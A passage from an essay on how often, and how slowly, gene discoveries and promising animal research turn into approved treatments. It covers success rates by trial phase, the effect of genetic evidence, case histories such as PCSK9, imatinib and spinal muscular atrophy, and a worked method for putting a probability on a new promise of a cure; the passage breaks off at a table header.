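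Bailey works for Cruelty Free International, which campaigns against animal experiments, and judged the findings strictly. Some of those counted as failures have since made progress. Cancer drugs that block *ras* genes were counted as a failure because regulators had approved none by 2020. In May 2021 the FDA approved sotorasib, which blocks one mutant form of a ras protein in lung cancer, although by a different route from the one researchers were pursuing in 1995. Pig organ transplants were also counted as a failure, but in 2022 surgeons put a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient. Neither has delivered what the newspapers promised, but in both cases it was premature to call the general idea a failure after 25 years.

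In the largest count, more treatments got through the early steps. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, collected treatments from 122 reviews of animal research. Among 281 whose first animal study was at least ten years old, half had reached a study in people, 40% a randomised trial and 5% approval. Results in animals and people agreed 86% of the time. The many small early trials and unpublished disappointing results help explain how agreement could be so high when only 5% of treatments won approval. Only 1% of treatments for circulatory diseases, including stroke, won approval, compared with 20% for cancer, though the cancer figure rests on 15 treatments.

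*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, September 2026) is a narrower review of 1,257 studies, published between 1990 and 2010, that tested treatments for sudden injuries in rodents and other small animals. A fifth of the studies led to trials in people. Those trials involved 83 drugs with a known outcome, and three of them (3.6%) won approval as new drugs for the injury the researchers had tested in animals. Another 29 had approval for something else, and counting those as successes would make the rate about ten times higher. The 3.6% is not comparable with the 5% of the 101 papers, because all 83 drugs had already reached people. Measured from the animal study onward, the success rate would be lower.

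### The 24-year lag

Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Alexiou and colleagues (2008) studied treatments that were reported as effective between 1990 and 2004 in at least one study cited more than 1,000 times. For each treatment, they found the year in which someone first described, made or patented the substance. According to the results reproduced in Science-Based Medicine, the median translation lag from that year to the first highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the lags ran from 14 to 44 years. The median was 27 years when measured from the first drug of the same type.

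The 24-year figure comes from a sample of only successful treatments, though people often quote it as the time a discovery takes to become a treatment. Suppose 100 discoveries are made in the same year and five become treatments, after 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 years. The median lag for those five is 20 years, but only three of the 100 discoveries have become treatments by then. Telling a patient "about 20 years" would be badly misleading, because it leaves out the 95 discoveries that never become treatments.

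Choosing treatments by the date of their success also distorts the lag in other ways. A substance discovered in 1985 could enter the sample only if it succeeded by 2004, so slow successes among recent discoveries are missing. Any substance in the sample that was first isolated in 1930 had a lag of at least 60 years. Vitamin E and oestrogen had been available for decades before observational studies in the 1990s claimed that they saved remarkable numbers of lives. In such cases the lag mostly reflects how long it took for somebody to make a new claim about an old substance.

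Many of those claims were wrong. The median lag was 44 years for treatments whose benefits later studies contradicted or shrank, and 17 years for those that held up. The 17-year figure is therefore better for a treatment that works, though it measures the time to a famous paper, not to patients getting the drug. Ineichen and colleagues also could give medians only for treatments that got through, because fewer than half of the animal-tested treatments had reached people. Those medians were 5 years to the first human study, 7 to a randomised trial and 10 to approval. Too few treatments had been approved to put an upper limit on the last figure. Nearly a third of the treatments that had reached people had done so before the first published animal experiment, so it is doubtful that medicine generally moves from animals to people.

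### Once a drug reaches people

The records are much better for drugs that enter clinical trials. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) covers 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, counting each combination of a drug and a disease separately. Of these, 47.3% got through phase 1, 28.0% through phase 2 and 55.0% through phase 3, and regulators approved 91.8% of those that applied. The overall chance is the product:

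0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 6.7%

The FDA's guide for patients also implies 6 or 7%, but it puts the highest failure rate in phase 3, while Citeline puts it in phase 2. Phase 2 is usually the first serious test of whether a drug has any effect on the disease.

The 6.7% produced by this multiplication does not describe any real group of drugs, because the drugs in phase 3 during a given decade are mostly not the ones that were in phase 1. Citeline's method also counts each disease separately. If a company tests one drug against five cancers and wins approval for one, the method records one success and four failures, even though the company has a drug it can sell. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, therefore divided first approvals by the number of drugs that had entered phase 1. They give 10% as the usual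 industry benchmark.

By Citeline's method, the overall clinical success rate fell from 10.4% in 2014 (pharmaphorum, *Clinical development rates are falling*) to 7.9% by about 2020 (In Vivo, *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*) and 6.7% in 2023. Industry-wide rates did not change in 2025, Roland (2026) notes in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. Among small companies, 75% of programmes that used AI passed phase 1 in the latest three years, a much higher rate than for comparable programmes without it, but they did no better in phase 2. The AI group was small, and too few of its drugs had finished phase 3 to compare.

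Trials also take longer than the FDA's guide suggests. The median time from the first human trial to approval reached 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that patient enrollment was slow and that the gaps between trials had grown by three months. Even if the science works, a forecaster who promises in 2026 to see a disease cured within ten years, when no drug for it is yet in trials, is assuming that development will go faster than the median.

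In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) put the failure rate of drugs entering trials at between about 80% and 91% in every period since the 1960s, with the peak in the 2000s and 2010s. Several of them belong to organisations that oppose animal testing, and their explanation for the failures reflects that, but the failure rates come from other people's studies. Researchers made thousands of gene discoveries during those decades, but the average failure rate didn't visibly improve. Companies were also taking on harder diseases and competing with better existing drugs, so the average can't show whether the genetics helped.

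### Does genetic evidence improve the odds?

There is good reason to think genetic evidence should help predict which drugs will work. People inherit their gene variants more or less by chance, much as patients in a randomised trial are assigned a drug or a placebo. If people who inherit a less active version of a protein get less heart disease, a drug that blocks the protein has already passed a kind of natural trial. Such evidence should help most in phases 2 and 3, where drugs fail because they don't work.

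Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *The support of human genetic evidence for approved drug indications*, compared drugs at each stage of development with known links between genes and diseases. Only 2.0% of the drug mechanisms in preclinical research had direct genetic support, but 8.2% of those behind approved drugs did. Mechanisms without support had evidently dropped out at a higher rate. They estimated that choosing genetically supported targets could double the success rate in clinical trials.

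Minikel and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, repeated the exercise with far more data and got a ratio of 2.6. They paired each drug target with the disease a company was trying to treat, and counted the pair as supported if human genetics linked the same gene to the same disease or a very similar one. The ratio is then

P(approval | genetic support) ÷ P(approval | no genetic support)

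with both probabilities starting from phase 1. If 13 of 100 supported programmes won approval, and 50 of 1,000 unsupported ones, the ratio would be 13% ÷ 5%, or 2.6. About 7% of the pairs in their data had support. Applying that share and that ratio to Citeline's 6.7% gives a chance of about 16% with genetic support and 6% without. The two datasets differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it puts the benefit in proportion. Five out of six supported programmes would still fail.

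The advantage was largest in phases 2 and 3, as the theory predicts. It was also larger, at 3.7, when the support came from single-gene diseases, where researchers can usually be sure which gene is responsible. The size of a variant's effect on risk made little difference, which supports Collins's 2010 warning to science writers about variants with modest effects.

Collins's examples, diabetes drugs that were older than the genetic findings, also illustrate the main weakness of the ratio. A database that lists those findings as "support" credits genetics with a prediction nobody made. A drug's success can also create genetic evidence for its target, because scientists study the targets of successful drugs more closely and, when a variant lies between two genes, may be tempted to choose the one with a famous drug. To address this, King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic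 support twice as likely to be approved?*, checked whether older genetic evidence predicted later approvals. It did for single-gene diseases, but they did not establish the same for evidence from GWAS. The claim that GWAS support, known in advance, doubles a drug's chances of approval is therefore less well supported than the headline ratio suggests.

Other differences between the two groups of programmes could matter too. Drugs for rare inherited diseases often have smaller trials and little competition, and regulators may be more lenient. Minikel and colleagues looked at drugs with official rare-disease status and concluded that these did not explain the higher ratio for single-gene diseases. A company that trusts genetics may also give a supported drug more money and a second chance after a poor trial, and no database records this. Programmes are also not independent, because once one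 drug against a target works, rivals copy it, and each copy can add another success to the supported group.

Evidence from trials that ended early makes it less likely that the whole advantage of genetic support is an artefact. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, sorted 28,561 such trials by the reason given for stopping. Trials that stopped because the drug didn't work were less likely to have genetic support. Together, the studies make it very likely that the advantage is real. "About double" is a safer estimate than 2.6, and even that may be too high for GWAS evidence alone.

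### Better odds, and still no treatment

Companies can therefore be right to pursue genetic evidence while patients are right to say that most gene discoveries have done nothing for them. The ratio of 2.6 applies to drugs that have already entered trials, and most gene discoveries never lead to a trial. Suppose that 1,000 discoveries lead within twenty years to trials of 100 drugs, each for a different disease, and that 16 are approved instead of the six expected without genetic support. The drug companies have benefited greatly from genetics, but the families affected by the other 984 discoveries have a diagnosis and no drug. The figure of 100 is invented. Nobody has followed a complete set of gene discoveries as Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed their 101 papers, and such a study would be the most useful one to have.

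The share of rare diseases with an approved drug is an indirect measure of how often gene discoveries lead to treatments. *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions targeted by orphan drug designations and approvals* (Fermaglich and Miller, 2023) reports that the FDA approved drugs with rare-disease status for 392 rare diseases in the forty years to 2022, or around 5% of all rare diseases. Most rare diseases are genetic, but the 392 include many rare cancers, so the share for single-gene diseases could be different. Even if all 392 were single-gene diseases, they would equal only about 8% of the 4,692 disease genes that Antonarakis counted in 2021. That comparison is crude because one gene can cause several diseases and several genes can cause the same disease.

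A count of approvals leaves out treatments that need no new drug, such as blood-letting for haemochromatosis or the taurine that Antonarakis's patients took by mouth. It also includes drugs that only ease symptoms. By this measure, Huntington's disease has had a treatment since 2008, when the FDA approved tetrabenazine, which calms the jerking movements but does not slow the disease.

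## Why some discoveries led to treatments sooner than others

People with high cholesterol got a drug that acts on the cause of their disease 12 years after a gene discovery, but Huntington's patients are still waiting for one. Comparing such waits is fair only if they all start and end with the same kind of event. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* lists published estimates of time lags in medicine, which vary widely with the events chosen. In one set of drug histories, the time from the research that made each drug possible to the drug's arrival on the market ranged from 11 to 67 years, with a mean of 28.

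In the table below, each translation lag starts when researchers identified the altered gene, or the exact change in its protein. It ends when US regulators first approved a treatment chosen or designed because of that knowledge. Tetrabenazine does not count for Huntington's disease, because doctors in other countries were using it before anyone found the gene.

| Disease and gene | Cause identified | First US approval | Lag in years | Benefit of that drug | Patients it suited |
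|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol, *PCSK9* | 2003 | Alirocumab, 2015 | 12 | LDL cholesterol about 60% lower | People with heart disease or inherited high cholesterol for whom statins were not enough |
| Chronic myeloid leukaemia, *BCR-ABL* | 1985 | Imatinib, 2001 | 16 | In the main trial, 83% of patients alive after ten years | Nearly all |
| Progeria, *LMNA* | 2003 | Lonafarnib, 2020 | 18 | About 2.5 years of extra life over 11 years of follow-up | Nearly all, but only about 400 children worldwide have the disease |
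| Ovarian cancer, *BRCA1* | 1994 | Olaparib, 2014 | 20 | Tumours shrank in 34% of patients, for about 8 months | Carriers, about 15% of patients, after three other treatments |
| Spinal muscular atrophy, *SMN1* | 1995 | Nusinersen, 2016 | 22 | 51% of treated infants gained movement skills, against none of the controls | Nearly all |
| Cystic fibrosis, *CFTR* | 1989 | Ivacaftor, 2012 | 22 | FEV₁ up by 10 to 11 points | 4–5% |
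| Duchenne muscular dystrophy, *DMD* | 1986 | Eteplirsen, 2016 | 30 | Missing protein restored to less than 1% of normal | About 13% |
| Sickle-cell disease, *HBB* | 1957 | Hydroxyurea, 1998 | 41 | Attacks of pain nearly halved | Adults with frequent attacks |
| Huntington's disease, *HTT* | 1993 | None | 33 so far | None | None |

The median lag is 22 years, however long a treatment for Huntington's disease takes. But *How long does biomedical research take?* calls the choice of a starting point "to some extent arbitrary", and two of these lags depend heavily on it. The lag for sickle-cell disease falls from 41 years to about 20 if it starts when researchers isolated the gene in the late 1970s. The lag for leukaemia rises from 16 years to 41 if it starts in 1960, when researchers first saw the abnormal chromosome.

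The end point also doesn't reflect how many patients a drug helps or how well it works. Cystic fibrosis and spinal muscular atrophy both reached it in 22 years, but nusinersen suited nearly everyone with spinal muscular atrophy, while most cystic fibrosis patients waited until 2019 for a drug that worked well for them.

### PCSK9: a protein people can live without

Liver cells remove LDL, the harmful form of cholesterol, from the blood with receptors on their surface, and they normally reuse each receptor many times. The protein PCSK9 attaches to these receptors and makes the cell destroy them, so more PCSK9 leaves fewer receptors and more LDL in the blood.

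In 2003 Marianne Abifadel, Catherine Boileau and colleagues found an overactive form of PCSK9 in French families who had very high cholesterol but no fault in either of the two main genes then known to cause it. Two years later, according to *A narrative review of PCSK9 inhibitors*, researchers in Dallas found people with low LDL cholesterol whose PCSK9 did not work.

These people gave drug developers unusually good evidence of what a drug might do. According to *The PCSK9 revolution and the potential of PCSK9-based therapies to reduce LDL-cholesterol*, people with one completely inactive copy of the gene had an 88% lower risk of cardiovascular disease over 15 years, though that estimate is very imprecise because it came from fewer than 90 carriers. Researchers also found three adults with no working PCSK9 at all, whose LDL was seven to eight times lower than normal. They were an apparently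 healthy American woman, a woman from Zimbabwe and a Frenchman with diabetes. Three people can't rule out a rare harm, but they did show that an adult can live without the protein, and nobody had such evidence about huntingtin.

Developing and testing a drug against PCSK9 was also comparatively easy. The protein circulates in the blood, so a drug does not have to enter a cell to block it, and companies already knew how to make antibodies against proteins in the blood. A blood test shows within weeks whether LDL has fallen. Regulators trusted that measurement because large trials of statins had already linked lower LDL to fewer heart attacks.

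Alirocumab was the first drug of this kind to be approved (Regeneron, 2015). At the time, nobody knew whether it prevented illness or death (Cardiac Interventions Today, *FDA Approves Praluent for High LDL Cholesterol Patients; European Agency Recommends Approval*, 2015). Later trials found that it and a similar drug did prevent heart attacks and strokes. *The discovery of PCSK9 as a pivotal point* puts the reduction in cardiovascular risk at 15%, or 1.5 to 1.6 percentage points, for people already taking statins. This means about 65 people had to take one of these drugs during the trials for one of them to avoid a serious event. The natural experiment had suggested a much larger benefit, probably in part because carriers have low LDL from birth and the trials lasted only a few years.

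The antibodies have to be injected, and their high price limited sales. The FDA (2026) has since approved the first pill that blocks PCSK9, 23 years after the gene discovery. It too was tested mainly for its effect on cholesterol, in two trials with 3,207 adults already taking statins.

*Neuronal Circuit-Based Computer Modeling as a Phenotypic Strategy for CNS R&D* calls the 12 years from gene discovery to drug approval for PCSK9 "amazingly short", and *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* describes PCSK9 as an outlier. *Association of low frequency and rare coding sequence variants* looked for more genes like it by testing over 200,000 variants in 56,538 people, but found no new gene linked to LDL cholesterol.

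### Imatinib: one enzyme that is always on

Chronic myeloid leukaemia begins when two chromosomes swap pieces in a single blood stem cell. The swap joins parts of two genes, *BCR* and *ABL*, and the joined gene makes an enzyme that never switches off and drives the cell to multiply. The enzyme needs a molecule called ATP to work, and the drug imatinib blocks it by occupying the pocket where ATP would bind.

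In 1990 researchers showed that the joined gene alone could give mice a similar leukaemia, which suggested that blocking one enzyme might be enough to treat the disease. Chemists at Ciba-Geigy, now part of Novartis, were already making molecules to block related enzymes. Brian Druker, a cancer doctor in Oregon, tested them on patients' cells, and trials of one began in 1998. Of the 54 patients in the first trial who took at least 300 milligrams a day, 53 regained normal blood counts, usually within four weeks. US regulators approved the drug less than three years after the first patient took it.

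Imatinib's developers had no equivalent of the healthy woman without PCSK9. Mice bred without normal ABL were often sickly and died young, which might have deterred a cautious company. But a cancer drug can work without repairing the faulty cells, as long as it harms them more than it harms the rest of the body. Most cancers are harder to treat than the early stage of this leukaemia because several mutations drive them, and blocking one leaves the others active.

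*BRCA1* took longer to lead to a treatment because it offered no obvious drug target. Its protein repairs broken DNA, and carriers' tumours have usually lost that protein. In 2005, 11 years after the gene was identified, two laboratories reported that cells without the protein die if a drug also blocks PARP, an enzyme used in another kind of DNA repair. Carriers' healthy cells survive because they still have one good copy of *BRCA1*. Chemists had already been working on PARP blockers for other purposes, and one of them, olaparib, was approved in 2014.

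Progeria makes children age prematurely and die of heart disease in their teens. A drug that could treat it already existed when the gene was discovered. The altered protein keeps a fatty tag that fixes it to the wall of the cell's nucleus, where it does damage. Lonafarnib, which had failed as a cancer drug, stops the cell from attaching the tag. Trials began in 2007, four years after the gene discovery, but approval took another 13 years. Because there were so few patients, researchers had to wait to see whether treated children lived longer than untreated children in past records.

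### Spinal muscular atrophy: a spare gene

Babies with the severe form of spinal muscular atrophy usually die or need permanent help with breathing before they are two. They lack a working *SMN1* gene, which nerve cells in the spinal cord need to survive. But they have at least one copy of *SMN2*, a nearly identical gene. One altered base in *SMN2* makes cells leave a section, exon 7, out of most of the RNA they make from it, so they produce only a little of the full protein.

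Nusinersen is an antisense drug, like tominersen, the failed Huntington's drug. Tominersen causes cells to destroy the RNA it attaches to, but nusinersen makes them keep exon 7 in the *SMN2* RNA. Patients with more copies of *SMN2* tend to have milder disease, which had already suggested that this might work. The drug also works whatever mutation has disabled *SMN1*. In cystic fibrosis, by contrast, doctors have to match drugs to groups of mutations, and *What Can RNA-Based Therapy Do for Monogenic Diseases?* cites a database with more than 2,100 variants of *CFTR*.

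Both drugs came from Ionis, and doctors inject both into the fluid around the spinal cord. The nerve cells that nusinersen has to reach are in the spinal cord, whereas tominersen's main target was deep in the brain. SMA also progresses quickly, which made the nusinersen trial short. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *FDA approves nusinersen for use in rare genetic condition* describes a trial in which 121 babies received either the drug or a mock procedure. Early results were convincing enough for the company to apply for approval, and approval came less than three months after it completed its application, according to Cure SMA's *FDA Approves Spinraza for SMA*.

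Three months before approving nusinersen, the FDA approved eteplirsen, which also changes which sections of RNA a cell keeps but did much less for patients. Eteplirsen makes muscle cells skip a section of the Duchenne gene so that they can make a shortened form of dystrophin, the missing muscle protein. *FDA Approves Exondys 51* (2016) says that about 13% of patients have a suitable mutation. Advisers had voted 7 to 3 against approval, some of them unconvinced by a trial with 12 patients, according to The Scientist's *Conditional FDA Approval for Fatal-Disease Drug*. Eteplirsen did less than nusinersen partly because muscle makes up a large part of the body and little of the drug gets into it. The two drugs also differ in chemistry, and the body clears eteplirsen quickly and cells take it up poorly.

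### Sickle-cell disease: a known cause and no tools

In 1949 Linus Pauling's group showed that patients with sickle-cell disease have an abnormal form of haemoglobin, and by 1957 Vernon Ingram had traced the difference to one amino acid. When the altered haemoglobin gives up its oxygen, it sticks together into long fibres that distort the red cells. The cause of sickle-cell disease was then understood at least as well as that of any other inherited disease, and blood is easy to sample.

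Haemoglobin is much harder to block than an enzyme because an adult's blood contains hundreds of grams of it, and patients need it to carry oxygen. The first drug that acted directly on sickle haemoglobin, voxelotor, did not arrive until 2019, and Pfizer withdrew it in 2024 after trial data suggested more attacks of pain and more deaths among patients taking it. Replacing the gene was impossible in 1957 because nobody could yet isolate a gene or put one into a blood stem cell.

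Researchers had an early clue to how sickle cell disease might be treated. Doctors noticed in the 1940s that babies with the disease stay well while they still have fetal haemoglobin, and later found adults with the sickle mutation who keep making it and have few symptoms. Hydroxyurea, an old cancer drug, raises fetal haemoglobin somewhat. For a stronger effect, researchers had to learn how the body stops making it. Genome-wide association studies in 2007 and 2008 pointed to a gene called *BCL11A*, and a team led by Stuart Orkin showed that this gene switches off fetal haemoglobin. Casgevy edits the DNA that keeps *BCL11A* active in developing red cells, so the cells make more fetal haemoglobin.

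That history is a partial answer to Joyner and Paneth's 2019 complaint that GWAS had not filled drug companies' pipelines, because a GWAS helped to produce one of the most effective treatments for a single-gene disease. The last tool needed was CRISPR editing, which dates from 2012. *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology* stresses that an approved treatment followed in less than 12 years, as fast as with PCSK9. Neglect may also have slowed progress. Most sickle-cell patients in the United States are Black, and in the decade to 2018 the government spent more than three times as much on research per cystic fibrosis patient as per sickle-cell patient.

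### Which features went with speed

Five features might explain the differences: a tissue that drugs can reach, a function that needs to be blocked rather than restored, a fast and trusted measurement, human evidence that the intended change is safe, and tools that already existed when researchers found the cause. The table lists the diseases from fastest to slowest, with Huntington's last, and rates each on all five features.

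| Disease | Reachable tissue | Block, not restore | Fast, trusted measurement | Human evidence of safety | Existing tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol (PCSK9) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chronic myeloid leukaemia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Progeria | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ovarian cancer (*BRCA1*) | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Spinal muscular atrophy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
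| Cystic fibrosis | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duchenne muscular dystrophy | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Sickle-cell disease | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Huntington's disease | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Two features best match how quickly treatments followed the discoveries, namely whether the drug blocks something and whether the tools for developing it already existed. In the four fastest cases, the drug blocks something and at least some of the chemistry was ready. Human evidence of safety does not match the order at all, because the slower diseases had it more often than the faster ones. Treatments that restore a normal function always have this evidence, since healthy people already live with that function. The evidence can therefore only distinguish between cases where the drug blocks something, and of those five, only PCSK9 had it.

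These are weak hypotheses. Anyone filling in such a table already knows how each case turned out and can use "partly" to make the entries fit. Chance can also produce a neat pattern in nine cases. An irrelevant feature found in five of the nine diseases would occur in all four of the fastest about 4% of the time (5 of the 126 ways to pick five diseases from nine). Someone who considered 20 such features, all independent of each other, would have a 56% chance of finding at least one that fitted as well as blocking does.

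Heart disease also provides a counterexample. CETP is another blood protein that affects cholesterol, and some people in Japan who lack it have high HDL, the "good" cholesterol. Pfizer developed a pill, torcetrapib, that blocked CETP and raised HDL by about 70%. It appeared to have all five features, but in 2006 the company stopped a trial of some 15,000 people because more patients were dying on the drug than without it. HDL could be measured quickly, and many cardiologists trusted it, but raising it did not protect patients. It is much easier to judge which measurements are reliable after the trials are over.

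A better test of these features would use cases that played no part in choosing them. *Drug development advances in human genetics‐based targets* reviews eight genes, including *PCSK9*, whose loss seems to protect people from disease. A drug against another of the eight, *ANGPTL3*, was approved in 2021, about ten years after researchers found people who lacked the gene. Another company dropped a different drug against the same target because it increased liver fat. The other six genes could provide such a test if someone predicted in writing now which of them will lead to treatments first.

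Metabolic diseases offer some independent evidence that existing tools help. *The Metabolic Treatabolome and Inborn Errors of Metabolism Knowledgebase therapy tool* (2025) counted treatments for 18% of 1,564 inherited metabolic diseases, but for 60% of those that affect vitamins and related substances. In many of those diseases, patients can swallow the substance their body lacks. Much of the evidence for the treatments comes from case reports, so some may work less well than the count implies.

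### Do lists of broken promises select failures?

Gene discoveries often lead to treatments, but promises that come true on time get little coverage. Cystic fibrosis gene therapy became famous because it disappointed people. In 2009 Collins objected to drawing general lessons from cystic fibrosis, since every disease is different. He cited progeria, where the discovery of the gene had led to a drug in trials within five years. Joyner and Paneth chose their examples mainly from common diseases, where genetics had been least successful.

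But progeria is a selected example too, as are the nine diseases in the lag table above. Eight of those nine have an approved treatment based on the cause, whereas Fermaglich and Miller found FDA-approved drugs for only around 5% of rare diseases. A disease usually has to attract money and researchers before it becomes well known, so a list of well-known diseases probably makes gene discovery look more productive than it is. But such a list exaggerates how far the results fell short of what people were told.

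Starting from approved drugs causes a similar error. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* reports that about 60% of the drugs approved in the decade before 2022 had support from human genetics. Readers can infer very little from that figure about the share of genetic findings that lead to a drug. Some of the support also came after the drug, as it did for statins.

Treacy, Childs and Scriver (1995) came much closer to a fair list in *Response to treatment in hereditary metabolic disease*. They followed up 65 inherited metabolic diseases that an earlier team had picked at random from a standard catalogue, and scored how treatment for each disease changed seven outcomes, including length of life, growth, schooling and work.

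| Effect of treatment | 1983 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed every sign of the disease | 12% | 12% |
| Helped partly | 40% | 57% |
| Made no difference | 48% | 31% |

About 11 of the 65 diseases went from untreatable to partly treatable in ten years, but the number that doctors could treat completely stayed at about eight. Treacy and colleagues credited the progress to transplants, better drugs and better support for patients, not to gene discovery. They chose diseases whose causes doctors understood unusually well, so a random sample of all genetic diseases would probably have done worse.

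The 18% in the 2025 count doesn't mean that treatment has got worse since 1993, because the newer count used a different definition of a treatable disease. Sequencing has also added hundreds of very rare diseases to the total, many of which nobody has tried to treat. *Mapping the landscape of treatable inborn errors of metabolism* counted genes in a medical reference work instead and found targeted treatments for 155 of 656, or 24%.

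A fair list of gene discoveries would include every gene that researchers first linked to a disease in a fixed period, or a random sample of them, whether or not anyone had promised a cure. *A resource to explore the discovery of rare diseases* has dated such discoveries back to 1967, so much of the data already exists. Discoveries from 1996 to 2006 would work well, because all of them will have had at least 20 years to produce a treatment by the end of 2026. Researchers would count every discovery, including those that led to no treatment, and record whether regulators had approved a treatment based on the gene, when, how much it helped and what share of patients could use it.

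Judging the promises would require a separate list of them, compiled from old newspapers, press releases and speeches by someone who did not yet know which had come true. Scientists may promise cures mainly for the diseases they think are easiest to cure, in which case promises would come true more often than discoveries lead to drugs. Or they may promise most where patients are desperate and donors generous, in which case promises could come true less often.

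## Turning the record into a probability for a new promise

Nobody has compiled a fair list of gene discoveries or of the promises that followed them, so anyone judging a new promise has to use the existing rates, which are imperfect but good enough to reveal a forecast that is ten times too high. Suppose that in 2026 a laboratory reports in a leading journal that blocking a newly identified protein protects mice from an inherited kidney disease, and its university announces that a cure is coming.

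### From a promise to a base rate

A promise that "a cure is coming" needs a resolution criterion before anyone can assign it a probability. A workable one would be "By the end of 2046, US or European regulators have approved a treatment for this disease that works by blocking this protein." Whether the treatment cures anybody needs its own criterion. Wording can also be too strict. In 2020 McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, in *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, asked forecasters 26 questions about COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, but could score only six when they wrote up the results. Many of the questions were about vaccines with a full US licence, and the first vaccines had only emergency authorisation.

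The forecaster then needs a reference class, and the 101 papers from around 1980 that openly promised a new treatment closely match the kidney announcement. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* found that five of them had led to a licensed use by October 2002, a base rate of 5%. The exact 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 11.2%. If the true rate were 1.6%, five or more successes would occur only one time in forty, as would five or fewer if it were 11.2%. The interval accounts for luck in a small count, but not for possible differences between research in 1980 and in 2026.

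The probability would be different for another class or event. The table's rates for drugs come from *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*, and its rates for cell and gene therapies come from *Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France*.

| Reference class | Event | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Papers promising a treatment | Extensive use after about 20 years | 1% |
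| Papers promising a treatment | Licensed use after about 20 years | 5% |
| Papers promising a treatment | Positive randomised trial after about 20 years | 19% |
| Psychiatric drugs entering phase 1 | Approval | 6.2% |
| All drugs entering phase 1 | Approval | 9.6% |
| Cell and gene therapies entering phase 1 | Approval | 10.8% |
| Cell and gene therapies in phase 3 | Approval | 44.1% |

The kidney laboratory has a result in mice and no drug, so 5% is the right place to start. A fundraiser who quoted the 44% would be pretending that the project had already passed two phases of trials. It is safest to choose the reference class before looking at its rate.

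A narrower class of past promises may fit a new one better but contain too few cases to estimate a success rate well. *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials*, a 2011 essay, notes that one stroke drug could be grouped with other stroke drugs, with drugs that protect nerve cells, or with drugs whose names begin with "n". It recommends grouping drugs by the disease process they are meant to change. Its example is semagacestat, which was meant to reduce amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Patients who took it in a trial became demented sooner. Eight other anti-amyloid drugs had already failed in trials or proved too toxic, which should have lowered expectations. But eight failures out of eight are compatible with a true success rate of up to 37%. In 2023 US regulators gave full approval to an anti-amyloid drug, lecanemab, which modestly slows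 the disease.

The next step is to adjust the probability for features of the case. Genetic evidence for a target roughly doubles a drug's chance of approval once the drug is in trials. If the same holds for earlier research, which nobody has shown, the probability for the kidney promise rises from 5% to 10%. The features linked to faster treatments, such as blocking a protein rather than restoring one, were identified in hindsight from nine diseases, so they justify only a small further change.

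Timing needs a separate estimate. The 5% already includes a deadline, because the count stopped about 20 years after the papers appeared. Multiplying it by the chance of arriving within 20 years would count the delay twice. If the university had promised a treatment by 2036, the calculation would be

P(by 2036) = P(by 2046) × P(by 2036, if it arrives by 2046)

Of the eight well-known diseases that got a treatment based on their cause, four had one within 20 years and none within ten. One in five is therefore a generous guess for the last term, so the estimate is 10% × 0.2, or 2%. The chance that a treatment will ever arrive is higher than 10%, since some successes take more than 20 years.

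### What the announcement adds

The university's confidence is also evidence, and we can use Bayes' rule to work out how much weight to give it. The rule is simplest in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, a 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is the share of successful discoveries that come with such an announcement, divided by the share of unsuccessful ones that do. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 discoveries, of which 50 will lead to a treatment.

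| What an observer sees | Among the 50 successes | Among the 950 failures | Likelihood ratio | New chance of a treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The university announces a coming cure | 48 | 893 | 1.02 | 5.1% |
| A company pays for a large trial with a fixed endpoint and end date | 30 | 38 | 15 | 44% |

If universities announce nearly every discovery as a coming cure, an announcement raises the estimated probability of a cure only from 5% to 5.1%. Such announcements carry little information, even if they are all sincere, because the universities would have said much the same about a discovery that was going to fail.

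The company's trial is informative because few companies would pay for one without good reason to expect success. Actual approval rates suggest a smaller but still substantial effect. Cell and gene therapies have a 10.8% chance of approval when they enter phase 1 and a 44.1% chance in phase 3, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 6.5. Part of that ratio reflects the results of earlier trials, not the company's willingness to pay. A company can also badly misjudge a drug with its own money at stake, as Roche did with the Huntington's drug tominersen.

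All 101 papers contained a promise, so the 5% is already the success rate of discoveries that came with one. A forecaster who starts from that rate should not adjust it for the promise.

### How much a specialist's confidence is worth

Jonathan Kimmelman, a bioethicist at McGill University, has spent years testing whether specialists can predict the results of clinical trials. He and others usually judge the forecasts by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

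Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) ran the largest of these studies, *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*. They wrote to the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 of the investigators made forecasts about their own trial. The last column of the table shows the likelihood ratio for an investigator saying that success was more likely than not, calculated from the published figures.

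| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score | Likelihood ratio |
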